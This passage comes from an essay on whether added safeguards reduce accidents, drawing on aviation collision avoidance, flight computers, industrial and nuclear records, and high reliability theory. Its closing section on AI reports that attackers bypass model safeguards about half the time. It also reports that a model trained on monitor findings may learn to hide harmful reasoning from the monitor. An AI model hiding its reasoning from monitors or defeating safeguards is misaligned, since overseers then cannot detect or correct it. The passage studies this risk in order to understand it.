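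People shirk only when they know they have a backup, find checking tiresome and expect that nobody will trace a missed problem to them. A hospital can change that last expectation by recording what each nurse found before the two compare answers. Individual responsibility also discourages overcompensation, but it does so more when the person taking the extra risk would be harmed than when someone else would, as when a driver endangers pedestrians.

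Managers may meet these conditions more fully than drivers do. The officials who decided to launch Challenger knew about the second O-ring, were under pressure to go ahead and shared the decision with many others. Much the same can be true of a company that releases an AI model because it trusts the safeguards. But the experiments measured students, nurses and drivers making quick, repeated choices, so they are weak evidence of how much risk an organization would take in a single large decision.

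## Engineering measurements: comparing the harm prevented with the harm added

Behavioral experiments can show that people take less care when they feel protected, but they seldom count the resulting accidents. Engineers have estimated how many accidents one airliner safeguard, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), prevents and how many it causes. TCAS uses radio signals from nearby aircraft to detect a possible collision. It first alerts the pilots to look for the other aircraft. If the danger grows, it issues an advisory, which is an order to climb, descend or change vertical speed. When both aircraft carry TCAS, the devices coordinate by radio so that one crew climbs and the other descends.

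### The risk ratio

The risk ratio is the risk of collision with TCAS divided by the risk without it. A perfect device would have a ratio of 0 percent, and a device with no effect on the risk would have a ratio of 100 percent. A ratio above 100 percent means the device increases the risk of collision. The ratio is the sum of an unresolved part, which covers collisions that TCAS failed to prevent, and an induced part, which covers collisions that would not have happened without TCAS.

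Mid-air collisions are too rare to count, so Raynaud and Arino (2006), in *Final report on the safety of ACAS II in the European RVSM*, estimated the ratio by simulation for EUROCONTROL, Europe's air traffic organization. They started with radar recordings of 1.72 million flight hours at cruising altitudes of 29,000 to 41,000 feet and found 1,131 encounters between pairs of aircraft. They used these to build a statistical model that could generate many more similar encounters, and they simulated each one with and without TCAS. They counted near collisions, in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, and assumed that one in ten would be a real collision.

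At cruising altitudes the risk ratio was 1.7 percent, of which TCAS itself induced 0.5 percentage points. Without TCAS, there would be about 170 collisions in 10 billion flight hours. With it, there would be about three, of which TCAS would cause one and fail to prevent two. TCAS therefore prevents well over 150 collisions for each one it causes.

Across all altitudes the ratio was much higher, at 19.6 percent, which is still a fivefold reduction in risk. It was higher because at lower altitudes fewer aircraft carry TCAS and more are climbing or descending.

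### What the ratio assumes about pilots

TCAS works only if pilots obey it. Raynaud and Arino assumed that 90 percent do, based on flight recorders from four European airlines. In recordings from the early 1990s, pilots reacted to fewer than half of the advisories. The table gives the risk ratio at cruising altitudes under different assumptions.

| Who follows the advisories | Risk ratio |
|---|---|
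| Both pilots in every encounter | 0.3% |
| 90 percent of pilots | 1.7% |
| Only one pilot in every encounter | 4.4% |
| 80 percent of pilots | 4.9% |

If one pilot in five ignores the advisories instead of one in ten, the risk nearly triples. Later data suggest that a 90 percent compliance rate was optimistic. EUROCONTROL's *Collision risk due to TCAS safety issues* (2010) examined French and British radar data from 2009. When TCAS ordered a climb or descent, crews did nothing or went the wrong way in 14 percent of cases above about 13,500 feet and 26 percent of cases below that altitude. Some of these crews may have seen the other aircraft and judged that they would miss it.

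Whether TCAS advisories make an aircraft safer depends on how its pilot responds to them. Raynaud and Arino compared an aircraft that receives advisories with the same aircraft when its TCAS gives only traffic alerts. Advisories cut the risk to 12 percent of the alerts-only level for a pilot who responds as most pilots do, but raised it to 109 percent for one who always ignores them. Ignoring them adds risk because the other aircraft's TCAS chooses its own advisory on the assumption that both crews will obey. If the first aircraft's TCAS orders a climb and its pilot descends instead, the other crew may be descending too.

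### The Überlingen collision

In the simulations of cruising aircraft, every near collision that TCAS induced involved one crew following its advisory and the other flying against its own. Two crews had responded this way over Überlingen, in southern Germany, on the night of July 1, 2002.

A Boeing 757 cargo jet and a Tupolev 154 passenger jet were on converging paths at 36,000 feet. The controller in Zurich noticed late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. As they began to do so, their TCAS issued a command to climb, but they kept following the controller's instruction. The Boeing's crew also descended, as their TCAS commanded. The controller, who had heard no reply, repeated his instruction, and the Tupolev descended faster. The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people aboard.

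Other safeguards had failed that night. German accident investigators reported in 2004 that a controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger on his screen and tried to telephone Zurich. He could not get through, because technicians had taken the main telephone system out of service for maintenance and the backup was faulty.

The collision meets the test for an accident caused by a safeguard. The controller's first instruction to descend came before the TCAS advisory to climb, so the Tupolev would probably have descended even if neither aircraft had carried TCAS. In that case, the Boeing would have stayed at 36,000 feet, and the Tupolev would have passed roughly 1,000 feet below it.

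The Tupolev's crew had two sources of instructions and had to decide which to trust, which is the central problem in Downer's regress. International rules now require pilots to follow the advisory even if a controller tells them otherwise. According to Raynaud and Arino, the risk at cruising altitudes would fall by about half if every pilot did so.

### The reversal flaw

TCAS could have saved the aircraft even after the Tupolev's crew disobeyed, by reversing its advisories and telling the Boeing's crew to climb. Both aircraft carried Version 7.0, which could reverse an advisory, but not while the two aircraft were at almost the same height and both climbing or both descending. The designers wanted to be sure which aircraft was higher before a reversal. At Überlingen the two aircraft descended at almost the same height, so TCAS never reversed its advisories.

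Engineers had found this flaw in simulations early in 2000, more than two years before the collision. The flaw also contributed to an accident near Yaizu, Japan, in January 2001, when two airliners narrowly missed each other.

An early estimate put the risk of collision from flaws in version 7.0 at 2.7 in 100 million per flight hour, or one collision every three years in European airspace. This was more than 25 times the rate that regulators tolerate for catastrophic equipment failures. The reversal flaw accounted for 2.2 of the 2.7, although people often attribute the whole figure to it. The rest came from a badly worded advisory, "Adjust vertical speed, adjust", which always meant to climb or descend more slowly. Several European airlines reported that crews did the opposite in about 5 percent of cases. In 2003 the crew of an Airbus over France received this advisory while climbing toward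 another Airbus, and almost doubled their rate of climb. The two aircraft passed 300 feet apart vertically and less than a mile apart horizontally.

Engineers calculated the figure for the reversal flaw by multiplying the frequency of the dangerous situation, about once in 211,000 flight hours, by the chance that it would end in a collision, about 1 in 200. But the frequency was based on only two events at one airline. When EUROCONTROL added later data in 2010, the estimated combined risk from both flaws fell to about 1 in 100 million, or one collision every seven and a half years. A different method of calculation would give risk estimates a quarter as high.

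The accident record fits the lower figures better. Europe had no second collision of this kind in the eight years after Überlingen. If such collisions happened once every three years on average, the chance of eight years without one would be about 7 percent. If they happened once every seven and a half years, it would be about 34 percent.

Even the revised estimate for the reversal flaw is about 70 times the induced risk that Raynaud and Arino calculated for cruising altitudes. The later estimate is higher partly because it covers all altitudes and includes collisions that TCAS failed to prevent as well as those it caused. But a gap this wide also suggests that engineers know the induced risk much less precisely than a figure of 0.5 percent implies.

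Version 7.1 corrected both flaws. It monitors whether each aircraft is obeying its advisory and can reverse the advisory sooner if one is not. It also replaces the confusing phrase with "Level off, level off". Europe made it mandatory in 2015, 13 years after Überlingen, according to the aviation news site FlightGlobal. The changes made the software more complicated but clearly reduced the risk in later simulations of similar encounters.

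### ACAS X: fewer advisories and less risk

The successor to TCAS is a family of systems called ACAS X, and the version for airliners is ACAS Xa. While TCAS follows fixed rules about time and distance, ACAS Xa estimates where the other aircraft is likely to go and weighs the risk of a collision against the drawbacks of an unnecessary advisory.

EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) compared ACAS Xa with TCAS version 7.1 in simulated encounters equivalent to about 30 billion flight hours. When all pilots followed the advisories, the risk ratio was between 3.7 and 4.2 percent for ACAS Xa and about 4.9 percent for TCAS. When one of two pilots ignored them, the risk was up to 47 percent lower with ACAS Xa than with TCAS. ACAS Xa also issued about 60 percent fewer advisories in encounters taken from real radar data.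 A better way of judging danger can therefore reduce both missed dangers and false alarms.

ACAS Xa performed worse than TCAS in some encounters. Between 5,000 and 13,500 feet, when both aircraft carried a collision avoidance system, it induced more near collisions than TCAS did. In some of these, one aircraft was climbing or descending after another, and an advisory to level off took a crew through the other aircraft's altitude. The added risk was about a tenth of the overall benefit. ACAS Xa also gave no corrective advisory in 13 of 86 very close encounters, compared with 2 for TCAS. EUROCONTROL found that this did not noticeably raise the risk of collision, but recommended warning pilots that they might pass close to another aircraft without an advisory.

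Aircraft have been allowed to use ACAS Xa in European airspace since March 2025, according to the International Federation of Airworthiness, but airlines do not have to install it. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has recommended that the government require ACAS X on new and existing airliners.

The NTSB made that recommendation after a regional jet and an Army helicopter collided near Washington on January 29, 2025, killing 67 people. Wagner (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, explained that the jet's crew received a traffic alert about 20 seconds before the collision but no advisory. TCAS gives no advisories to an aircraft descending below 900 feet because its designers wanted to avoid needless ones near the ground. The NTSB found that the jet still had version 7.0, but the corrections in version 7.1 affect only advisories,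 so they would not have helped.

Wagner reported that ACAS Xa has the same height limit. When investigators lowered the limit to 300 feet in simulations, the risk of a near collision fell by more than 90 percent. This is a strong reason to reconsider the limit, but a lower one would probably also produce more needless advisories for crews who are seconds from landing, and an abrupt climb at that height has dangers of its own.

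### AFTI/F-16: computers that rejected one another

TCAS causes harm when people and devices disagree. Healthy computers disagreed with one another in NASA's tests of the AFTI/F-16, an experimental fighter flown in the early 1980s. The aircraft had three digital flight computers so that it could keep flying if one failed, with a simpler analog system as a backup. Mackall (1988) described the tests in *Development and Flight Test Experiences With a Flight-Crucial Digital Control System*.

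The three computers did not share a clock. One argument for this design is that a shared clock could fail and disable all three. But without one, the computers read the sensors at slightly different moments. Suppose a reading changes by 100 units a second and one computer takes it a hundredth of a second after another. The two readings then differ by 1 unit, although nothing is wrong. If the software multiplies the reading by five to calculate a command, the commands differ by 5 units.

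The redundancy management software compared the computers' results and rejected any that differed too much from the others. It could not distinguish a broken computer from a healthy one that had taken its reading at a different moment. In ground tests it sometimes rejected healthy computers, so engineers widened the allowed difference. This reduced false rejections but made real faults harder to detect. On the 36th flight, an error in the control software threw the aircraft out of control for a few seconds. Engineers later found that one of the aircraft's control surfaces had blocked the airflow to a sensor during the upset, and that the sensor's wrong readings had fallen within the wider limits.

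On the 44th flight, sensor noise and small differences in timing led each computer to classify the others as failed, although nothing on the aircraft had broken. The analog backup did not take over, because the designers had not expected two computers to fail at once. The pilot flew home on a single digital computer, with no protection if it failed.

Mackall concluded that design oversights had caused more anomalies, and more serious ones, than hardware failures or software errors had. This finding is often cited as evidence that redundancy management was the main source of trouble. It does support that view, but design oversights also include mistakes that could have occurred in an aircraft with only one computer.

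The tests also can't show whether three computers were worse than one. Test flights are meant to expose design errors, and a short program gives parts little time to wear out. Over thousands of hours of service, engineers would correct many design errors, while parts would go on failing. An aircraft with one flight computer and no backup would be lost the first time that computer failed in the air. The tests do show that a new system can lose all its redundancy at once, without any of the failures that redundancy is meant to guard against.

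### Industrial plants: false shutdowns and shared failures

Industrial plants seldom have a measure comparable to the risk ratio. They collect data on spurious activation, which adds harm, and on common-cause failure, which reduces the benefit, but usually not on the accidents that safeguards prevented.

Many oil and gas plants have systems that close valves or stop equipment when a sensor detects danger. Lundteigen and Rausand (2008), in *Spurious activation of safety instrumented systems in the oil and gas industry*, explained that a false shutdown loses production, stresses equipment, and creates hazards when workers restart the plant. They also found that the formulas engineers often used could underestimate the frequency of false shutdowns because those formulas left out some causes, such as a working flame detector responding to sunlight.

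Fire protection provides one of the few counts of deaths caused by a safeguard. Some systems put out fires by filling a room with carbon dioxide, which can suffocate anyone inside. The US Environmental Protection Agency (2000), in *Carbon Dioxide as a Fire Suppressant*, found records of 51 incidents since 1975 in which the gas killed 72 people and injured 145. Many of the systems went off by accident during maintenance or testing. In July 1998, for instance, a system at a government laboratory in Idaho released its gas without warning while a crew was working on electrical equipment, and one worker died.

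These records do not count the people the systems saved from fires. Even if they did, it may be more useful to compare carbon dioxide with another way of putting out the same fires. Water sprinklers can ruin electrical equipment, but they do not suffocate anyone. Where sprinklers would work, the deaths from carbon dioxide are hard to justify even if the gas saves more people than it kills.

Nuclear plants have the best records of common-cause failure, which matters most in systems with many backups. Eide and colleagues (1999) used plant records from 1984 to 1995 to study the automatic shutdown systems of Westinghouse reactors. They estimated that such a system would fail about once in 50,000 attempts if no operator stepped in, mostly because of failures that several channels shared. Adding another identical channel would therefore have made little difference.

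A failure of this kind had happened at the Salem plant in New Jersey in February 1983. Two circuit breakers could each shut the reactor down, but both stuck when the automatic signal arrived. An operator shut the reactor down by hand about 25 seconds later. Investigators discovered that the breakers had also failed three days earlier. Nobody had noticed because an operator had pressed the manual switch at almost the same moment as the automatic signal.

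The manual switch worked because it also operated a second mechanism inside each breaker, which did not depend on the part that had stuck. The NRC later required plants to connect the automatic signal to that mechanism too.

### What the measurements leave out

Even for TCAS, the benefit is a prediction. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS II Post-implementation Safety Case* (2011) concluded that the system reduces the risk of collision by a factor of about five, but acknowledged that it had no direct evidence of this from real flights, because collisions are too rare with or without TCAS. The report also said that pilots' responses were likely to become less consistent over time, and that EUROCONTROL had no continuing program to monitor them. Because the risk ratio depends so heavily on those responses, an estimate based on one period may not hold in the next.

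The risk ratio also includes only collisions. At Yaizu the two airliners missed each other, but one captain's sudden dive to avoid the other aircraft injured about 100 people. In the ratio, that encounter would be a success. Injuries from sudden maneuvers are unlikely to outweigh the collisions that TCAS prevents, but they are part of its net effect.

A more important omission is overcompensation. The ratio compares the same traffic with and without the device, so it can't detect whether people have made the traffic more dangerous because they trust the device. Aviation has a rule meant to prevent this. Raynaud and Arino explain that air traffic procedures must be safe enough without TCAS, which planners may treat only as a last resort. But according to FlightGlobal, ACAS Xa is essential to plans for flying aircraft closer together, because TCAS would produce too many needless advisories.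 If closer spacing raised the underlying risk by about a quarter, it would cancel the improvement that EUROCONTROL measured when pilots obeyed the advisories, but the risk ratio would still show the new system was better.

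## Long-run safety records: has the pessimism been borne out?

The strongest of the three claims is that adding safeguards to complex, tightly coupled systems generally fails to make them safer. An industry's accident rate is the most direct check on this claim because it includes effects that the risk ratio for a single device leaves out, such as closer spacing between aircraft or crews who have come to trust the device too much. If the claim is right, industries that run such systems should have much the same accident rates as they had decades ago, despite having many more safeguards.

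Perrow's theory gives a reason to expect safety to improve slowly. Downer (2010), in *Anatomy of a Disaster*, explains that a normal accident comes from a combination of small faults so improbable that it is unlikely to recur. Correcting those faults does little to prevent the next accident, which will come from a different combination. Fixes should work better for component failure accidents, because engineers can replace the part that broke. On this view, an industry's accident rate may fall for a while but should level off once most of the remaining accidents are normal ones.

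### Airline accidents

Airline safety has kept improving, with no sign of leveling off. In *Airline safety: Still getting better?*, Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra (2024) found that the worldwide risk of death fell 39-fold, from 1 in 350,000 passenger boardings in 1968–1977 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022.

In the newest figures, the airlines' trade association counted one fatal accident for every 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 and one for every 5.6 million in 2021–2025, so the rate fell by more than a third (IATA, 2026). There were eight fatal accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025, compared with a five-year average of six. But with an average of six, chance alone would produce eight or more in about one year out of four.

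In *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow conceded that aviation's accident rate had fallen, but predicted that the growth of air travel "guarantees catastrophic accidents on a monthly basis". In 2021–2025, fatal accidents happened about every two months and killed an average of 33 people on board. Even if all of them were normal accidents, there was only one fatal normal accident for every 5.6 million flights. Perrow's milder claim, that such accidents are inevitable, is compatible with any rate above zero.

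None of this shows that added safeguards caused the improvement. Over the same decades, airlines trained crews in simulators, navigation and weather forecasts improved, and crash investigations led to new rules. Some changes also made aircraft simpler. Perrow notes that the jet engine is less complex and more linear than the piston engine it replaced, so part of the improvement came from the kind of redesign he favored.

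Regional differences suggest how much these other factors can matter. Airlines in Africa and North Asia fly jets from largely the same manufacturers, with much the same backup systems. Yet according to IATA, jets had 5.37 accidents per million flights in Africa in 2021–2025 and 0.14 in North Asia. Both rates are imprecise, because they are based on only about three accidents a year in Africa and about one in North Asia. But the gap is roughly 38-fold, nearly as large as the worldwide fall in the risk of death since the 1970s. Maintenance, training, airports and aircraft age probably explain much of the gap, and they could in principle explain much of the worldwide improvement too.

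However, the strongest claim holds in aviation only if these other factors produced all of the improvement and the added safeguards contributed nothing or made matters worse. That is hard to believe, because in simulations one of those safeguards, TCAS, reduced the risk of collision about fivefold.

### Reactor core damage

Nuclear engineers measure experience in reactor-years, so two reactors running for five years make ten. Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* counts ten events that damaged a reactor core in about 19,000 reactor-years up to the end of 2021, or about one per 1,900 reactor-years. The three meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan in 2011 count as one event.

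Engineers use probabilistic risk assessment to estimate the frequency of accidents before any happen. They list the sequences of failures that could damage the reactor core, estimate how often each would occur, and add the results. The total therefore leaves out any sequence that nobody thought of, and analysts give a backup too much credit if they overlook a common-cause failure.

The table compares the record with several such estimates. The ranges in the first two rows are 95 percent confidence intervals, which allow for chance but not for disagreements about which events to count.

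| Basis | Core damage, per reactor-year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| All ten events | 1 in 1,900 | 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima only | 1 in 6,300 | 1 in 31,000 to 1 in 2,200 |
| US Reactor Safety Study, 1975 | 1 in 20,000 | |
| Recent assessments of restarted Japanese reactors | | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| Maker's estimate for the EPR, a newer French design | 1 in 1.6 million | |
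| Maker's estimate for the AP1000, a newer US design | About 1 in 2 million | |

WISE International, which campaigns against nuclear power, includes the makers' estimates in *Nuclear accidents and risk assessments*. It also cites the researchers Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, who wrote that statistical studies of accidents have "almost universally" found that these assessments greatly underestimate the risk.

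How badly the predictions failed depends on which reactors they covered. If every reactor in the world had matched the 1975 estimate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of ten or more events would have been less than one in a million, but the chance of three or more would have been about 7 percent. That estimate was for large American water-cooled reactors, which have had one meltdown, at Three Mile Island, in more than 4,000 reactor-years. That record is quite compatible with the estimate. Visualizing Energy cautions that the risk today is significantly lower than one in 1,900, and several early reactors with damaged cores, such as Fermi 1, had little in common with those now running.

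The accident rates estimated for the newest designs are too low to test against experience. The EPR's maker expects one accident in 1.6 million reactor-years. The world's reactors together add about 450 reactor-years annually, so they would need more than 3,500 years to accumulate that many. The estimates can still help engineers find a plant's weak points. Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016), writing for the NRC after Fukushima, describe risk assessment as an important aid to the agency's decisions.

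Backups can help even when predictions about them are too optimistic. At Fukushima, a single tsunami flooded most of the emergency generators, but without any generators, every long power cut would have endangered the core.

Whether core damage has become rarer is a better test of the strongest claim. Two of the three large accidents, Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, happened in the first 4,000 or so reactor-years, and only Fukushima happened in the next 15,000. The accident rate fell sharply, but chance could explain the drop. If the risk had never changed, there would still have been about an 11 percent chance of at least two of the three accidents falling in the early period. Even if the risk did fall, it is hard to tell why, as with the airline record, because US plants changed their training, procedures and control rooms as well as their equipment after Three Mile Island.

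### Carriers and controllers

High reliability theory began with organizations that seemed to have far fewer accidents than Perrow's theory would suggest. In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts of the University of California, Berkeley, began to study how US Navy aircraft carriers, the FAA's air traffic control and a Californian nuclear plant worked so well.

*Organisational accidents and resilience organisations*, a review by the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, gives La Porte and Consolini's figures for an aircraft carrier. In a typical six-month deployment, aircraft landed more than 10,000 times on a short, crowded and often wet flight deck without an accident. The crew moved aircraft across the deck more than 600 times a day, and two aircraft touched about once in every 7,000 moves, or roughly once every 12 days.

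The researchers attributed this partly to redundancy among people. Crew members had overlapping jobs, could see one another's work, and were expected to step in when they noticed a mistake. According to SINTEF's review, this works only if people can, first, observe and understand what their colleagues are doing and, second, are willing to question decisions and be questioned themselves. The wingman over Iraq failed to meet the second condition when he did not say that he could not identify the helicopters.

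The carriers also seemed to escape Perrow's dilemma about who should be in charge. On quiet days the crew followed the formal chain of command, but at busy times authority passed to whoever knew most about the problem, whatever their rank. Air traffic controllers did something similar when they gathered around a busy colleague to help keep watch. The psychologist Karl Weick added that a shared culture can coordinate people who make their own decisions, so an organization can be centralized and decentralized at once.

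It is less clear how safe the carriers were. If one landing in 10,000 ended in an accident, a carrier would still have about a 37 percent chance of completing 10,000 landings without one. Airliners, which have a much easier task, average about one accident in 800,000 flights. Dulac and colleagues point out that accidents are fairly common in carrier landings compared with many other hazardous activities. They also object to Roberts's test, which counts an organization as highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times but did not. Almost any hazardous organization could pass, since it could be said to have had a chance to fail every second.

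Their main objection is that the theory's best examples do not test Perrow's argument, because they are not tightly coupled. Air traffic control divides the airspace into sectors and keeps aircraft far apart, and a carrier can delay a landing or send an aircraft elsewhere, at least in peacetime, when the researchers visited. The researchers also wrote that people in these organizations knew almost everything technical about what they were doing, whereas nobody understands Perrow's complex systems that well. If the carriers and air traffic control are simple and loosely coupled, Perrow would predict their good records.

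This reply could be used to explain away any good safety record. Perrow admitted this problem in his footnote about circularity, and air traffic control was his example. Dulac and colleagues avoid it by pointing to design features that anyone could check without knowing the accident record.

Their objection is convincing, but it is also a problem for the strongest claim. Perrow says that separation rules and narrow routes loosened the coupling of air traffic control, and those rules are safeguards. Adding them moved the system out of the category in which safeguards supposedly fail, so the claim cannot cover every kind of safeguard.

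The nuclear plant the Berkeley group studied is a better test in principle, because Perrow classed reactors as both complex and tightly coupled. But even at the historical rate of one core-damage event per 1,900 reactor-years, a reactor has more than a 99 percent chance of running for ten years without one. The plant's good record is therefore weak evidence of how well it was managed.

Dulac and colleagues regard the space shuttle as the kind of system that high reliability theory needs to explain. Two of its 135 flights ended in disaster. Its engineers could not resolve every technical doubt before a launch, and at any time more than 3,000 of its roughly 4,000 most critical components were flying under waivers.

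### The exchange of 1994

In 1994 the *Journal of Contingencies and Crisis Management* published a debate about Sagan's book on nuclear weapons accidents. Perrow welcomed the book in his article *The Limits of Safety: The Enhancement of a Theory of Accidents*. He later explained in *Accidents, Normal* that he thought Sagan had strengthened the theory by showing how people make decisions under uncertainty and how rival groups within an organization put their own interests ahead of safety. Such groups may hide mistakes or draw the wrong lessons from them, so an organization can fail to learn even from a near miss.

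La Porte replied in *A Strawman Speaks Up* that Sagan had turned the Berkeley group's field studies into an optimistic theory the group had never proposed. He said the group had described how a few unusual organizations worked, without promising that others could avoid accidents by copying them. La Porte and Rochlin made a similar point in a rejoinder to Perrow, and saw the two lines of research as complementary. Sagan maintained that the two lines led to different expectations about accidents and about how well organizations learn.

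If La Porte and Rochlin described their own aims accurately, nobody in the debate believed that good management could prevent every accident. The two sides still disagreed about how often accidents would happen and how much redundancy could help, and they had no agreed way to measure either. Leveson and colleagues complain that each side can claim the same record, since a plane crash seems to support Perrow and the long decline in crashes seems to support his opponents. The nuclear weapons record can also be read both ways.

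### Refineries and chemical plants

Chemical plants have a less encouraging record than airlines. US regulators introduced new rules on process safety in the 1990s, but by 2006 accidents had fallen less than people in the industry expected. Most blamed companies for not putting effective safety programs in place. Perrow blamed a rise in petrochemical accidents on companies giving their most dangerous maintenance work to contractors with inexperienced and poorly trained employees, whose deaths were left out of the industry's safety statistics. Neither explanation depends on the complexity of the plants.

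Frederick Wolf tested Perrow's theory directly in *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001), scoring plants for complexity and coupling and then comparing their accidents. Sammarco, in *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems* (2005), knew of no other attempt to turn the theory into measurements.

Wolf's underlying research covered 36 refineries operating between 1992 and 1997, according to a longer account by Sammarco. Wolf scored complexity by multiplying together the number of possible states of each quantity, such as pressure, temperature or flow. A unit with three such quantities, each of which can be low, normal or high, has 27 possible states, and two such units together have 729. Wolf rated coupling at only two levels. Refineries that ran continuously were rated as tightly coupled, and those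 that worked partly or wholly in batches as less tightly coupled, because a batch can be delayed.

The complex, tightly coupled refineries had more accidental releases of hazardous material, and more fires and explosions. This supports Perrow's theory, and he cited an earlier version of the work as evidence for it. But the result has other possible explanations. A large refinery has more possible states than a small one, and also more pipes and joints that can leak. The score counts states whether or not the parts affect one another, so a plant made of many separate units could score as highly complex. And most of the releases and fires may have been ordinary component failures, which the theory was not meant to explain.

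Money is another possible explanation. Wolf (2002), in *Normal accident theory validated*, studied 70 US refineries and found that accidental releases were related to each refinery's resources. Wolf suggested that tight coupling may come partly from managers' budget decisions, not only from the process itself. A company short of money may keep fewer spare parts and staff, which removes slack, but it may also put off repairs. Comparing accident rates cannot easily separate the two effects.

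Wolf's tests concern complexity in general, not safeguards in particular. *Resource Availability, Commitment and Environmental Reliability & Safety*, which also covers 70 US refineries in 1993–1997, comes closest to testing safeguards. After allowing for complexity and coupling, it found no significant relationship between a refinery's capital spending on health, safety and the environment and its rates of releases or injuries. The strongest claim would predict this result. However, refineries may spend more because they have had accidents, which would hide any benefit, and some of the money probably went to controlling routine pollution. A sample of 70 may also be too small to reveal a modest effect.

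Sammarco's own experiment tested an earlier step in Perrow's argument, the idea that complexity confuses operators. Thirty-two people operated simpler and more complex versions of a simulated lighting control system and found the complex versions less predictable, harder to observe and harder to use. The results support the idea, but they are limited evidence about reactor accidents.

### Can anyone test the theory?

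Hopkins argued in *The limits of normal accident theory* (1999) that the theory's concepts are too poorly defined for anyone to be sure what it covers. He also thought it applied to very few accidents and was wrong in some crucial respects. Perrow had welcomed Sagan's ideas about group interests and power as an enhancement, but Hopkins thought such additions replaced the original theory. An accident caused by one department hiding information from another may be hard to prevent, but it can be explained without complexity or tight coupling.

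Wolf's research partly answers Hopkins's complaint about definitions by showing that researchers can define complexity and coupling precisely enough to compare plants within one industry. But the scoring was designed for refineries, and another researcher could reasonably have chosen a different formula. If the results had not supported Perrow's theory, his defenders could have said that the formula measured the wrong thing.

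Even experts may misjudge a system's complexity until something goes wrong. SINTEF gives the example of Snorre A, a Norwegian oil platform where a well blew out in 2004. The people planning the work had not considered it especially complex, and nobody had anticipated how the safeguards would conflict. Gas rose through the seabed beneath the platform, so the crew shut down the main power to avoid igniting it. But they needed that power to pump heavy mud into the well and stop the flow, and ships could not bring more mud because they too might ignite the gas.

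Snorre A supports Perrow's view that important interactions can go unnoticed, but it also makes his categories harder to use for prediction. If a platform looks simple before an accident and complex after it, a researcher who rates it afterward will almost always confirm the theory. Weick raised a related problem in his work on the 1977 Tenerife runway collision, which happened in poor visibility at an unusually crowded airport. He argued that a system can become more complex and more tightly coupled during a crisis, so a single rating for a whole industry may be misleading.

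### Which of the three claims the records weaken

The airline record is strong evidence against the claim that adding safeguards to complex, tightly coupled systems generally fails. Aircraft are in Perrow's most accident-prone category, and they became much safer while gaining safeguards. The reactor record is probably also evidence against it, but it contains too few accidents to be conclusive. Given the refinery studies, the claim could still be true of some industries.

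The records are not evidence against the claims that a safeguard can cause an accident and that a particular safeguard can raise total risk. MCAS caused two crashes, one in 2018 and one in 2019, while airline safety was improving over the long run. An industry that cuts its accidents from 100 a year to 40 may still use a device that causes five a year and prevents two, and removing it would cut the total to 37.

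## Research on AI safeguards: shared weaknesses, false positives and new targets

AI systems lack the long safety records of airlines and reactors, and developers replace models too often for such records to build up. But researchers can test a model with and without a safeguard and count how many harmful and harmless requests the safeguard blocks. These test requests may differ from real ones.

### The layers around a model

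The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) describes the usual layers of safeguards. Developers start with safety training, in which people or other AI models rate a model's answers and the developers adjust it to give more answers like those rated highly. They add guardrails, which are separate filters that check requests and answers. They also monitor the model's written reasoning and how people use the model. Some require a person to approve the plans of an agent, an AI system that can act by itself, for example by running code or sending email.

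The argument for stacking these layers is the same as in Reason's Swiss cheese model. The International AI Safety Report (2026) extends the idea to society, including measures such as offline backups and stockpiles of medicine, which would limit the damage if the technical safeguards failed.

In results that developers reported for models released up to July 2025, attackers who had ten tries got past a model's safeguards about half the time. If the tries were independent, a safeguard that stops about 93 percent of single attempts would still let through about half of the attackers who try ten times. Even several layers of safeguards can fail against an attack designed to break each one.

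One safeguard can also damage another. A monitor may detect a model planning something harmful in its written reasoning. But if developers then use those findings to train the model, it may learn to hide the reasoning while still acting harmfully, according to the International AI Safety Report's 2025 update. The monitor would then show nothing wrong, much as operators at Three Mile Island believed a valve had closed because its lamp was unlit.

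The 2026 report concludes that nobody can be sure how well safeguards will work once models interact with other models, tools and institutions. It calls current methods of managing AI risk "improving but insufficient".

### Normal accident theory applied to AI

In *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, Williams and Yampolskiy (2021) argued that giving AI a broader role in a system makes the system harder for operators to understand, and so more prone to normal accidents. They saw a similar risk in devices that explain what an AI system is doing. A wrong explanation can confuse an operator more than no explanation, much as two conflicting pressure gauges confused operators at Three Mile Island. They still thought explanations were worth adding, and that the risk was limited if the explanations were accurate enough or operators knew to question them.

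*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses normal accident theory to separate risks that follow a simple chain of events from risks that arise when many parts interact. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) also uses the theory. It objects that filters repair single components, whereas safety depends on how models, people, incentives and institutions work together. Where possible, it favours removing a hazard over guarding against it. For example, an agent without permission to delete a database needs no filter to stop it from doing so.

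Kroll and colleagues also argued that people knew about the hazards before disasters and did not act. They rejected the idea that disasters usually come from interactions nobody could have foreseen. Their view fits Chernobyl and several of the other accidents better than Perrow's account does.

AI systems also differ in how well they match Perrow's description. A chatbot that gives someone advice is loosely coupled, because the person can stop and think before acting on it. An agent that makes hundreds of changes a minute leaves people much less time to step in. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sensibly notes that anyone applying the theory to a particular AI system must explain which interactions matter.

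### Training methods that might fail together

Layers add less protection if the same conditions defeat them all. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compared seven methods of making AI models behave as people intend, and asked which of seven conditions might make each one fail. The table shows their judgments for five of the methods:

- **Human feedback:** people rate the model's answers.
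- **AI feedback:** another model rates them, following written rules.
- **Weak-to-strong training:** a less capable supervisor trains a more capable model.
- **Debate:** two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge.
- **Internal editing:** developers find and change patterns inside the model that correspond to ideas such as honesty. Dung and Mai call this representation engineering.

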